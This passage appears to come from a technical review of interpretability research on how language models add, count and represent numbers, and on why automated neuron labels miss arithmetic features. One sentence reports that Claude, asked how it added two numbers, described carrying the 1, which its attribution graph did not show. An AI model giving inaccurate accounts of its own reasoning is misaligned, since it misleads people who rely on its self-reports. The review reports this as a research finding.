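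To find these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues applied activation patching to one neuron at a time. In each of the later 16 layers, they kept the 200 most influential neurons, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. The neurons they kept were enough to keep the correct answer's logit close to the highest. They then compared the 3,200 neurons chosen for each operation with a hand-written list of patterns, and 91% matched at least one. A match required a 60% overlap between the prompts that most activate the neuron and the prompts that fit the pattern, so a matching pattern may not fully describe the neuron.

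Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit their pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. About two thirds of the answers were still correct because each prompt fits several patterns. Zeroing neurons from all the patterns that fit a prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

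Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, so a shortage of relevant neurons does not explain the wrong answers. Together, however, those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit on the prompts it got wrong.

Attribution can also pick out neurons that do arithmetic. Arora and colleagues found similar neurons by calculating attribution scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 sums and looking for scores that tracked a property of the answer. Some neurons' scores tracked its last digit, others its tens digit, and others whether it was odd or even.

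### How far the accounts agree

The same neuron can often serve as evidence both that language models add with algorithms and that they add with heuristics. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum is even follows a heuristic, but it also responds to a position on the circle of period 2. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), however, presents the two kinds of evidence as opposing views.

Digits and periods are just as hard to tell apart. A circle of period 10 for the whole number is the same as a circle for its last digit. The tens digit of 62 is at 216° on its own circle, while 62 is at 223.2° on the circle of period 100. For numbers below 100, the two angles differ by at most 32.4°, so a probe that finds one will usually find something close to the other.

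Findings differ on which parts of a model perform addition. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, mainly of a version of GPT-2 trained further on arithmetic, in which MLPs estimated the size of the answer and attention blocks computed remainders. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention mostly moves numbers around and that MLPs build the representation of the sum, including all its periodic components.

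A more important difference between the accounts is whether the model forms the sum as an intermediate result that later neurons share. In the rotation account it does, but a set of independent rules could work without one, because each neuron could respond directly to the two inputs. The percentages from the different studies can't resolve this, since some measure accuracy and others measure logits, and each intervention removes or replaces a different amount of the model. A better test is to move the supposed sum into a different task and see whether the model can use it there.

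### The same neurons add months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, asking it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February, rather than move six places around a circle of 12 months.

To show this, they found a small set of directions at layer 18 that carry the result, and copied the activations along those directions from one prompt to another. Copying from "six months after August" to an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Copying from 6 + 8 to a question about months made it answer February. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, copying the activations to an ordinary sum still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.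 In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. The table shows accuracy with these neurons zeroed, and with all the others in the layer zeroed instead. The calendar rows cover steps of up to one full cycle.

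| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in layer 18 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Zeroing more than 14,000 other neurons in the layer does far less damage than zeroing these 28. This comparison is a much stronger control than removing a random set of neurons. But the other 31 layers stay intact throughout, so it doesn't show that the 28 neurons add on their own. They perform one step, using inputs that earlier layers have prepared.

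The experiment also helps reconcile the other accounts. Each of the 28 neurons looks like a heuristic on its own because it is active for certain remainders. Together, neurons with the same period write vectors that add up to an angle encoding the sum. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons respond mainly to the starting time through one set of weights and mainly to the number of hours through another. The model multiplies the two results, giving the kind of product the trigonometric identity requires. But in plain addition both sets of weights respond to both numbers, so the details of the rotation are still unclear.

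*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) had earlier suggested a different method. It found circles of the seven weekdays and twelve months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Changing a day's position on its circle in early layers changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Feucht and colleagues also found such circles, but at the token for the day or month in the question. At the token where the model forms the sum, they reliably found a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Both findings can be right if the circle records which month the question mentions and the model then converts that month to a number.

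The weekday results are messier than the others. The sums came out shifted by four, as if Monday were 5, and Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Steering the model to a chosen sum along the periodic directions required ten times the strength and failed on some prompts. The study covered only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

### Why many small scores are normal

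In GPT-J, the neuron with the largest estimated effect on addition changes the correct answer's logit by 0.24. The direct effects of the MLPs total 8.20, and it takes about 700 neurons to account for 80% of the direct effect of the most important 1%. An attribution method applied to a sum should therefore produce a long list of neurons with modest scores, even if every score is accurate.

The order of the list depends on which wrong answer the researcher uses for comparison. In the made-up scores for 27 + 35, the total for 62 exceeds the total for 63 by 2.88, and the circle of period 2 accounts for 2 of that. If 62 is compared with 72 instead, the circle of period 2 contributes nothing and the whole difference comes from the circle of period 100. A neuron that detects even sums could therefore be at the top of the first list and missing from the second, even though it does the same thing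 in both cases.

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret the effect of ablating a single neuron. If several neurons support the same answer, removing one may not visibly change the output, so a small effect doesn't show that the neuron contributes nothing. A higher logit for the correct answer doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations of some of GPT-J's less important neurons with their averages, the correct answer's logit rose on average, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the logit rose a lot on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

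A shared neuron's label can also make it seem unrelated to a calculation it contributes to. Suppose a neuron with period 10 activates most strongly on dates, so its label is about months. It would look out of place in a list of neurons for 27 + 35, even though it helps with addition in both settings. This reuse has limits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that in earlier work, removing arithmetic neurons ruined arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

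Bible chapter and verse numbers form ordered lists, as months do, so a model might handle them with the same neurons, but Feucht and colleagues did not test Bible references. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. This research therefore leaves open how a model represents the "11" in 9.11, and whether that differs between a decimal and a verse reference.

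## How do models count, and where do counts go wrong?

An addition prompt contains the numbers to add, but a model that is counting has to build a number from text that may contain no digits, so the features involved can have labels about lists, spelling or line endings. Researchers have described one such count almost from start to finish. Open models are much less reliable when users ask them directly how many letters or items there are, and several studies from 2026 report that the right count is present inside models that give a wrong one.

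### Counting characters to fit a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters are already in the line, but its input tokens don't include their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including its space and full stop, so the line has to break.

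The model counts the characters since the last line break by adding up token lengths, which each token's vector already encodes. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the adding. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent ones, so its attention pattern roughly indicates how many tokens have passed since the break. The head's output in effect multiplies that number by four characters, about the average token length, and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

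Ten features represent the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at once, because the features are points along a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. On a straight line, 150 counts would either need very large differences in vector length or lie too close together to tell apart. Curving the line through six dimensions avoids both problems but creates a ripple that makes some distant counts slightly similar.

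Representing counts along a curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. The width of each finished line is available at the line break that ended it. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with slightly larger line widths. As a result, a head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One head alone responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them.

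Late in the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the predicted next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. In the example, a feature that combines the two quantities raises the logit of the line break and lowers the logit of "aluminum".

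Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the count. Zeroing the six-dimensional subspace in one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They could also disrupt the prediction by inserting strings such as "@@", which draw some of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break. The replacement used a single prompt, and it remains unclear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

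Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they used synthetic text with known counts. An automatic label based on the original texts would probably mention line breaks but not the count.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports similar geometry in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model was asked to write a sentence with a given number of words, three heads in layer 18 tracked how close the sentence was to its target length. The mechanism also works when the prompt states no length. After two random strings of the same length, between 30 and 50 characters, the model predicts that a third will match them. When the researchers patched in activations from the closing marks of shorter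 strings, the model predicted that the third would end at roughly the shorter length.

They then searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chats for places where these heads signal that an end is near. The examples they selected included tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and numbers rounded to a fixed number of digits. A unit that reads from these heads could easily be labeled as a DNA feature even though it carries a count.

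### A running count in a list

Models also use a stored count to answer explicit questions such as "How many apples are in the list?" Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, moved the activation of one list item in Qwen2.5-7B into a short prompt with a placeholder item and a counting question. The model's answer shows which number is stored in that activation. When the list repeated one word, the model answered "5" with a probability of about 1.00 for the fifth item and "9" with a probability of 0.84 for the ninth. In lists of different words, these probabilities fell to 0.57 and 0.12.

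The last item matters most. Zeroing it lowered the probability of the right total by 0.95 on average, while zeroing the question after the list lowered it by only 0.03. In another experiment, Hasani and colleagues patched the last few items of one list over the start of a second list. The next item in the second list carried the first list's total plus one, so the model had continued from the stored count.

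They built this test because the logit lens, a common alternative, was too noisy for numbers. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream of an earlier layer, to see which token the model would predict from that layer. Two of the studies below still rely on it to find where a count goes wrong.

### Late layers that favour a wrong number

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3, most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Yet a linear probe on the last token of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where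 the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%, so the model had already lost some of the information.

Datta and colleagues use the logit lens to attribute the remaining loss to the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention removed about 9% of probability from the right answer, and its MLP removed another 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%.

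These figures are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. They come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and they measure the gap between the model's final answer and the right one. A layer that only makes the model more confident in the answer it was about to give would also widen that gap. Activation patching provided some evidence of suppression, since patching in one late attention head in Qwen made the answer worse. Datta and colleagues say this head is in the final layer, which they number 32, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

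Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes a similar failure to routing, meaning that the count exists inside the model but does not reach the output. Asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces corrected Llama-3.2-3B's answer but not Llama-3.2-1B's. In all three failing models, an MLP block 85 to 93% of the way through the network introduced or restored the wrong number.

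Removing that block had mixed results. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing it left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 or 11 words and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 or 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words:

| True count | Answer with the MLP's output replaced |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 |

The answers follow the true count closely, whereas the intact model answered 14 for lists of ten or more words. This is good evidence that a late MLP can override a usable count, though it comes from one prompt per list length.

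The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fit that description. The logit lens gave 12 just before the block for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the block replaced one fixed wrong number with another. Venkatesh's claim that the model had the right count internally is based on probes with an R² above 0.99. But each extra "apple" lengthens the prompt by one token, so a probe could get the count from the length of the prompt even if the model hadn't counted anything.

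### A count in a direction the output layer barely reads

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) locates the problem in the geometry of the output layer. The layer has a row of weights for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. If the count is stored along a direction perpendicular to the digits' rows, changing the count doesn't change the digits' logits.

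In the main test, Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many cats appear in a passage. The passages varied in length and mentioned other animals, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed on length alone. Probes predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even when limited to nine digits. The cosine between the probe's direction and the digit rows was at most 0.032, about what a random direction would give. The corresponding cosine for the token the model was about to output was 0.115.

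An example shows how little a cosine of 0.032 passes on. The digit rows have an average length of 1.455, so a change of 10 along the count direction moves a digit's logit by at most

10 × 1.455 × 0.032 ≈ 0.47

if one ignores the final rescaling of the residual stream. With a cosine of 0.115 it would move by 1.67.

Garcia then tried to repair the model by retraining only the nine digit rows. This raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely, because other tokens scored higher than the digits. A second repair, training small additions to the attention weights, gave 96.0% on the restricted choice and 83.1% in free writing, on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. Garcia concludes that information also fails to reach the right place earlier in the model. But the training could instead have taught the model a better way to count,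 and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The geometric argument also has weaknesses. A direction along which the count rises steadily may not resemble the row for any single digit, especially if the model stores numbers on curves, as it does for addition and line lengths. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The right digit had a median rank of about 55,000 among 152,000 tokens in one analysis, but in another it ranked 9th when the count was one and 70th when the count was seven.

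### The same wrong answer can have different causes

These studies used different tasks, so their disagreements could come from the tasks or from the models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in tasks by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The table compares four of the models to show how much their errors vary. The column for even and odd lengths covers lists of 10 to 15 items, and the two probe and accuracy columns cover lists of common words.

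| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy on even minus odd lengths | Typical error | Probe correct when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | +40 points | Nearby even number | 85% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 39% | +24 points | Nearby even number | 90% |
| OLMo 2-32B | 30% | +5 points | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 47% | −24 points | Too low | 96% |

When counting common words, Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time on lists of ten but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven. Its tokenizer is probably not the cause, because all seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item.

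Ait Hou and colleagues then tested whether one repair works across models that make the same error. They multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses and halves it. This corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B. Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182. But in *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra report that suppressing late MLP blocks in two models of about 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without harming low ones. They also found that neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together inside the models than neighbouring low counts, which would make high counts easier to confuse regardless of what the late layers do.

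The evidence therefore favours several causes over one. A late MLP seems to matter in some Qwen and Llama models, and poor alignment with the output layer is plausible in Qwen3-8B, but neither has explained Gemma's errors. The most consistent finding is that a probe's count is more accurate than the model's own answer. *RepProbe* (2026) reports this even for models that count repeated actions in videos. The probe and the output layer receive the same final vector, but the probe recovers the count far more accurately, while the model's answers cluster on a few numbers.

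A successful probe doesn't show that the model has a count it could use. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, and it got every list of 11 to 15 wrong, so the information is not a single scale that continues upwards. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found directions in two models that predicted the running count well, with an R² of 0.91 and 0.83, but moving the activations along those directions did not reliably raise or lower the answer. Most of these results show that the count is easy to compute from the activations, but not that the model has computed it, so they don't establish that the model knows the count but cannot say it.

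### Counting with written-out reasoning

Shan and colleagues scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and compared models with and without written-out reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across twelve comparisons. Without it, median accuracy on the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

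The mechanism also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. A model that answers at once attends to many records from a single position and must combine them in one pass. When Shan and colleagues removed 32 of the attention heads that do this in Qwen3-8B, the count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true value, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads in the same layers. A model that reasons first lists the records one by one, and certain heads attend to the next record at each step. Removing those heads made Qwen miss the next record 60 percentage points more often, compared with 10 points for random heads.

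The model also uses the list to track its progress. Shan and colleagues patched the activations from one item of an unnumbered list into the item before it. The model then skipped a record, as if it had already listed it, in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma-4-E4B. When they patched an item with its own activations, Qwen skipped a record in no trials and Gemma in two. The patched activations contain the record as well as the count, so the model might be resuming from a place in the text rather than a number. Once the list is complete, the model no longer needs the original passage. Zeroing the records in that passage left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, while zeroing the written list cut it to 1%.

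Listing the items before counting them removes the patterns that Ait Hou and colleagues found. When told to list first, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B were both right at least 98% of the time. The gain seems to depend on the listing itself, since a version of Qwen trained to reason kept its bias toward even numbers when the prompt didn't ask for a list. Some errors remain even with listing, because if each step fails 1% of the time, a list of 20 is complete only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

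In the same experiments, Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on records about cities to read the total from the activations at the answer position, then tested it on records about flowers. Its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma when the models answered at once, but by 2 and 0 when they reasoned first. When the models don't reason first, their internal count is mixed with the subject of the things being counted.

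### Weak readout could put unrelated features at the top of the list

If a count reaches the output only faintly, smaller contributions can decide which number the model gives. Suppose a word contains two r's, and the logit difference between "2" and "1" is the sum of a contribution from the count and one from a feature about currency. The numbers are made up:

| | Count | Currency feature | Logit difference | Answer |
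|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong readout | +5.0 | −0.5 | +4.5 | 2 |
| Weak readout | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1 |

The currency feature does the same thing in both rows. When readout is strong, it has a small attribution score and removing it has no visible effect, but when readout is weak, it has the largest score and removing it corrects the answer. Attribution and ablation would both be accurate, but it would be more useful to know that the count contributes too little.

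This is an inference from the counting studies, none of which measured the attributions of unrelated features, but researchers could test it. If it is right, then when a model lists the items before answering, the count's contribution should grow, while the unrelated features should keep roughly the same scores and so fall in the ranking. If their scores shrink as much as the count's grows, something other than weak readout is involved.

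The rupee neurons are a good case to test. Datta and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models of the size Transluce used get only about 40% of letter counts right and mostly alternate between "1" and "2". In a model that alternates like this, suppressing many different groups of neurons might turn a wrong answer for "berry" into "two".

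## When does an unrelated label hide a feature that does arithmetic?

When a feature with an unrelated label scores high on a number, the score may be accurate and the label wrong. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from Anthropic researchers, who in March 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They then found one of the addition features active in astronomical tables, business accounts and bibliographies.

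### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" showed the model working on the size of the answer and on its last digit at the same time.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A second path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, these two results give the exact answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path has intermediate precision. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which is not what the graph showed.

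The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because no feature can detect every way of making a sum in one step. A feature's input is roughly a contribution p(a) from the first number plus a contribution q(b) from the second, and the feature is active when the total is above zero. For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The researchers call the intermediate features "lookup table" features because each stores one entry of an addition table.

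To test the graph, the researchers suppressed some features by reversing the sign of their activations. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The evidence that the two paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the exact wrong answers.

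### The same feature in tables and citations

The researchers next looked at ordinary texts that activate the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". In many of them, there was a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

One text was a table of the start and end times of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a row. In it, $35,820 follows $26,880, so the feature is probably adding 26 and 9 to get 35.

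The third example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal publishes one volume a year, a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal's first volume. For *Polymer*, that is 36 + 1959 = 1995. In the attribution graph for this citation, five features from the simple sums combine with two groups of features that represent journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year ending in 0.

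The researchers then replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. A change to some other year would have been much less informative. Still, an intervention that merely scrambled the last digit would produce an 8 about one time in nine, so repeating the swap on a few dozen citations would give far stronger evidence. The researchers also say they don't yet understand how the model determines that a text calls for addition or selects the numbers to add.

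Such citations are fairly common in the texts the researchers used to inspect features. Someone labeling this feature from the citations alone would have called it a bibliography feature, and it would have seemed out of place in a graph for 36 + 59.

An addition feature can also promote a number that isn't the answer. Claude correctly completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, but the features for 4 + 5 directly promote "9". When the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also support the correct answer by activating features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

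### Why labels miss the arithmetic

Choi and colleagues showed their label writer only 10 to 20 of a neuron's top excerpts at a time, and tested each candidate label on 20 more top excerpts and just five random ones.

If the Claude feature's top excerpts were all citations, the label "the year in a journal citation" would get a good score. It would predict high activations on the 20 top excerpts and low ones on the five random excerpts, which would rarely include a citation. Yet if last digits are evenly spread, only about 2 in 100 citations combine a 6 with a 9, so the label would be wrong about the other 98. To expose the error, the test would need to include citations on which the feature is inactive. Choi and colleagues similarly concluded from early use of their tool that a label should also predict the related texts in which a neuron is not active.

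Label writers also tend to see a topic when the real pattern is in the spelling. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, the candidate labels included technical information, which scored 0.01, and stability or reliability, which scored 0.08. The best candidate, word fragments containing "ab" (as in "stab", "LAB" and "CAB"), scored 0.86. Scoring was enough to rule out the topic labels here, but it can only find the right label if that label is among the candidates. A language model that reads 20 citations may never propose "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

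A polysemantic unit poses a different problem because one short description has to cover everything it does. Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Choi and colleagues wrote a separate label for each sign. One neuron responds to the East Coast of the United States with one sign and the West Coast with the other. But the researchers kept only the best-scoring description for each sign, so a label can leave out a weaker use. The Anthropic researchers found a feature with a weaker use like this in a graph for the sport that Michael Jordan plays. They grouped it with others under his name, but it was more active on the word "synergy", so its strongest activations alone would make it seem unrelated to basketball.

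If a few thousand citations activate a feature more strongly than any sum does, its top excerpts will include no sums, and a label based on those excerpts can easily miss the feature's role in arithmetic.

### What a feature writes

One remedy is to describe what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that combining descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs worked best on tests of both.

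Liu and Deng go further and analyze features without any texts. They compare the direction a feature reads with the model's input token vectors, and the direction it writes with the weights that produce the output logits. This gives a list of tokens that should activate the feature and a list of tokens it should promote. A feature passes their test if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors and stand out clearly from the rest. For example, a feature that promotes "freezer", "chilled" and "coldest" passes.

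On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers promote a coherent group of tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. The trend is the opposite on the input side. Many early features respond to particular tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the model.

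Many of the remaining features affect attention. Some change which earlier text a position attends to, and others change how much attention a position receives. Liu and Deng found that removing features of the first kind typically affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing other features of the same size, depending on the model and layer. For the second kind, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large. A feature that helps an attention head find the right number in a sum could therefore be essential without promoting any number.

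The test could also reject features that do arithmetic. A feature that equally promotes every number ending in 5 has a precise function, but it would probably fail because none of its tokens stands out from the others. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the lookup feature in the *Polymer* citation, they found that the feature's direct effect on the output was weak. Most of its influence came through later features for the sum, and a list of the tokens it directly promotes doesn't show that influence.

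A feature's effect can also depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in the same way each time. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had somewhat consistent effects, but those involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt mostly did not, presumably because the right output was different in each prompt. The study didn't test addition, but a feature that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 may well resemble the second group, since it has to promote 95 in one text and 45 in another. If so, a label based on its average effect would be vague.

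Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, a feature's influence can't be inferred by checking whether the output changes with its activation, even across a large set of texts. Suppose a model has two internal values, x and y, and y equals 3 on every prompt anyone has tried. A model that outputs x and one that outputs x + 100(y − 3) then give the same results on all of those prompts. But setting y to zero leaves the first model's output unchanged and lowers the second's by 300. Observing the models on those prompts can't reveal this difference, because y never takes a value other than 3.

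Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues ranked the model's features by how strongly their activations were associated with that answer. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. So a feature associated with an answer can make that answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

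### Good labels for models that have learned nothing

Even a high-scoring label may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which can't add or do anything else useful. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. A judge then used each label to decide whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

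In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained models. Scores fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the similar scores weren't due to the judge accepting any label.

A random network can still preserve the identity of its input token, and many features in random models respond to only one or a few tokens. Their labels can make them seem to represent concepts. One feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described people or entities with authority over something. Another was active on "Christian" in the name Hans Christian Anderson, and its label mentioned religion and technology. A feature that responds only to the token "11" could get a label about dates or scripture.

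Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers, which was not true of random models. Some of the trained models' features responded to a wide variety of tokens and still had an accurate label. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The Claude lookup feature also responds to varied tokens, since it is active on the equals sign in a sum and on other tokens in tables and citations.

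*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The two kinds also did about equally well, at 0.73 and 0.72, on a test of whether changing features can alter one fact about a city without altering others. However, in the version that came closest on labels, training could still move each direction as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the start, so these SAEs could learn a good deal.

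Label scores are therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does. A high score for "Bible verses" doesn't prove that a neuron represents scripture, and a strange label with a low score isn't a reason to think that the neuron does arithmetic.

### What would show that a feature does arithmetic

A feature with an unrelated label that activates on a sum could be doing arithmetic, but it could also be responding to a single token, to numbers in general, or to the format of the prompt. Measuring its activation while varying both numbers can help distinguish these cases. The Anthropic researchers did this for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

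Suppose a feature labeled "journal citations" gets a high attribution on 36 + 29. The grid below shows its activations on 16 sums, using made-up values.

| First number | + 18 | + 19 | + 28 | + 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Other kinds of feature would give different patterns on the same grid:

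| What the feature responds to | Where it would be active |
|---|---|
| The token "36" | All of the row for 36 |
| A second number ending in 9 | All of the columns for 19 and 29 |
| A sum ending in 5 | Eight cells, including 27 + 18 and 37 + 28 |
| A sum of about 55 | Eight cells, including 26 + 28 and 37 + 19 |
| Any addition prompt | All 16 cells |

A feature for the token "36" and one for any addition prompt would also be active on the single prompt 36 + 29, so only the other sums can rule them out. A real grid should be much larger, because someone who tries enough rules can find one that fits almost any 16 numbers. It also helps to choose the rule using half of the sums and test it on the rest.

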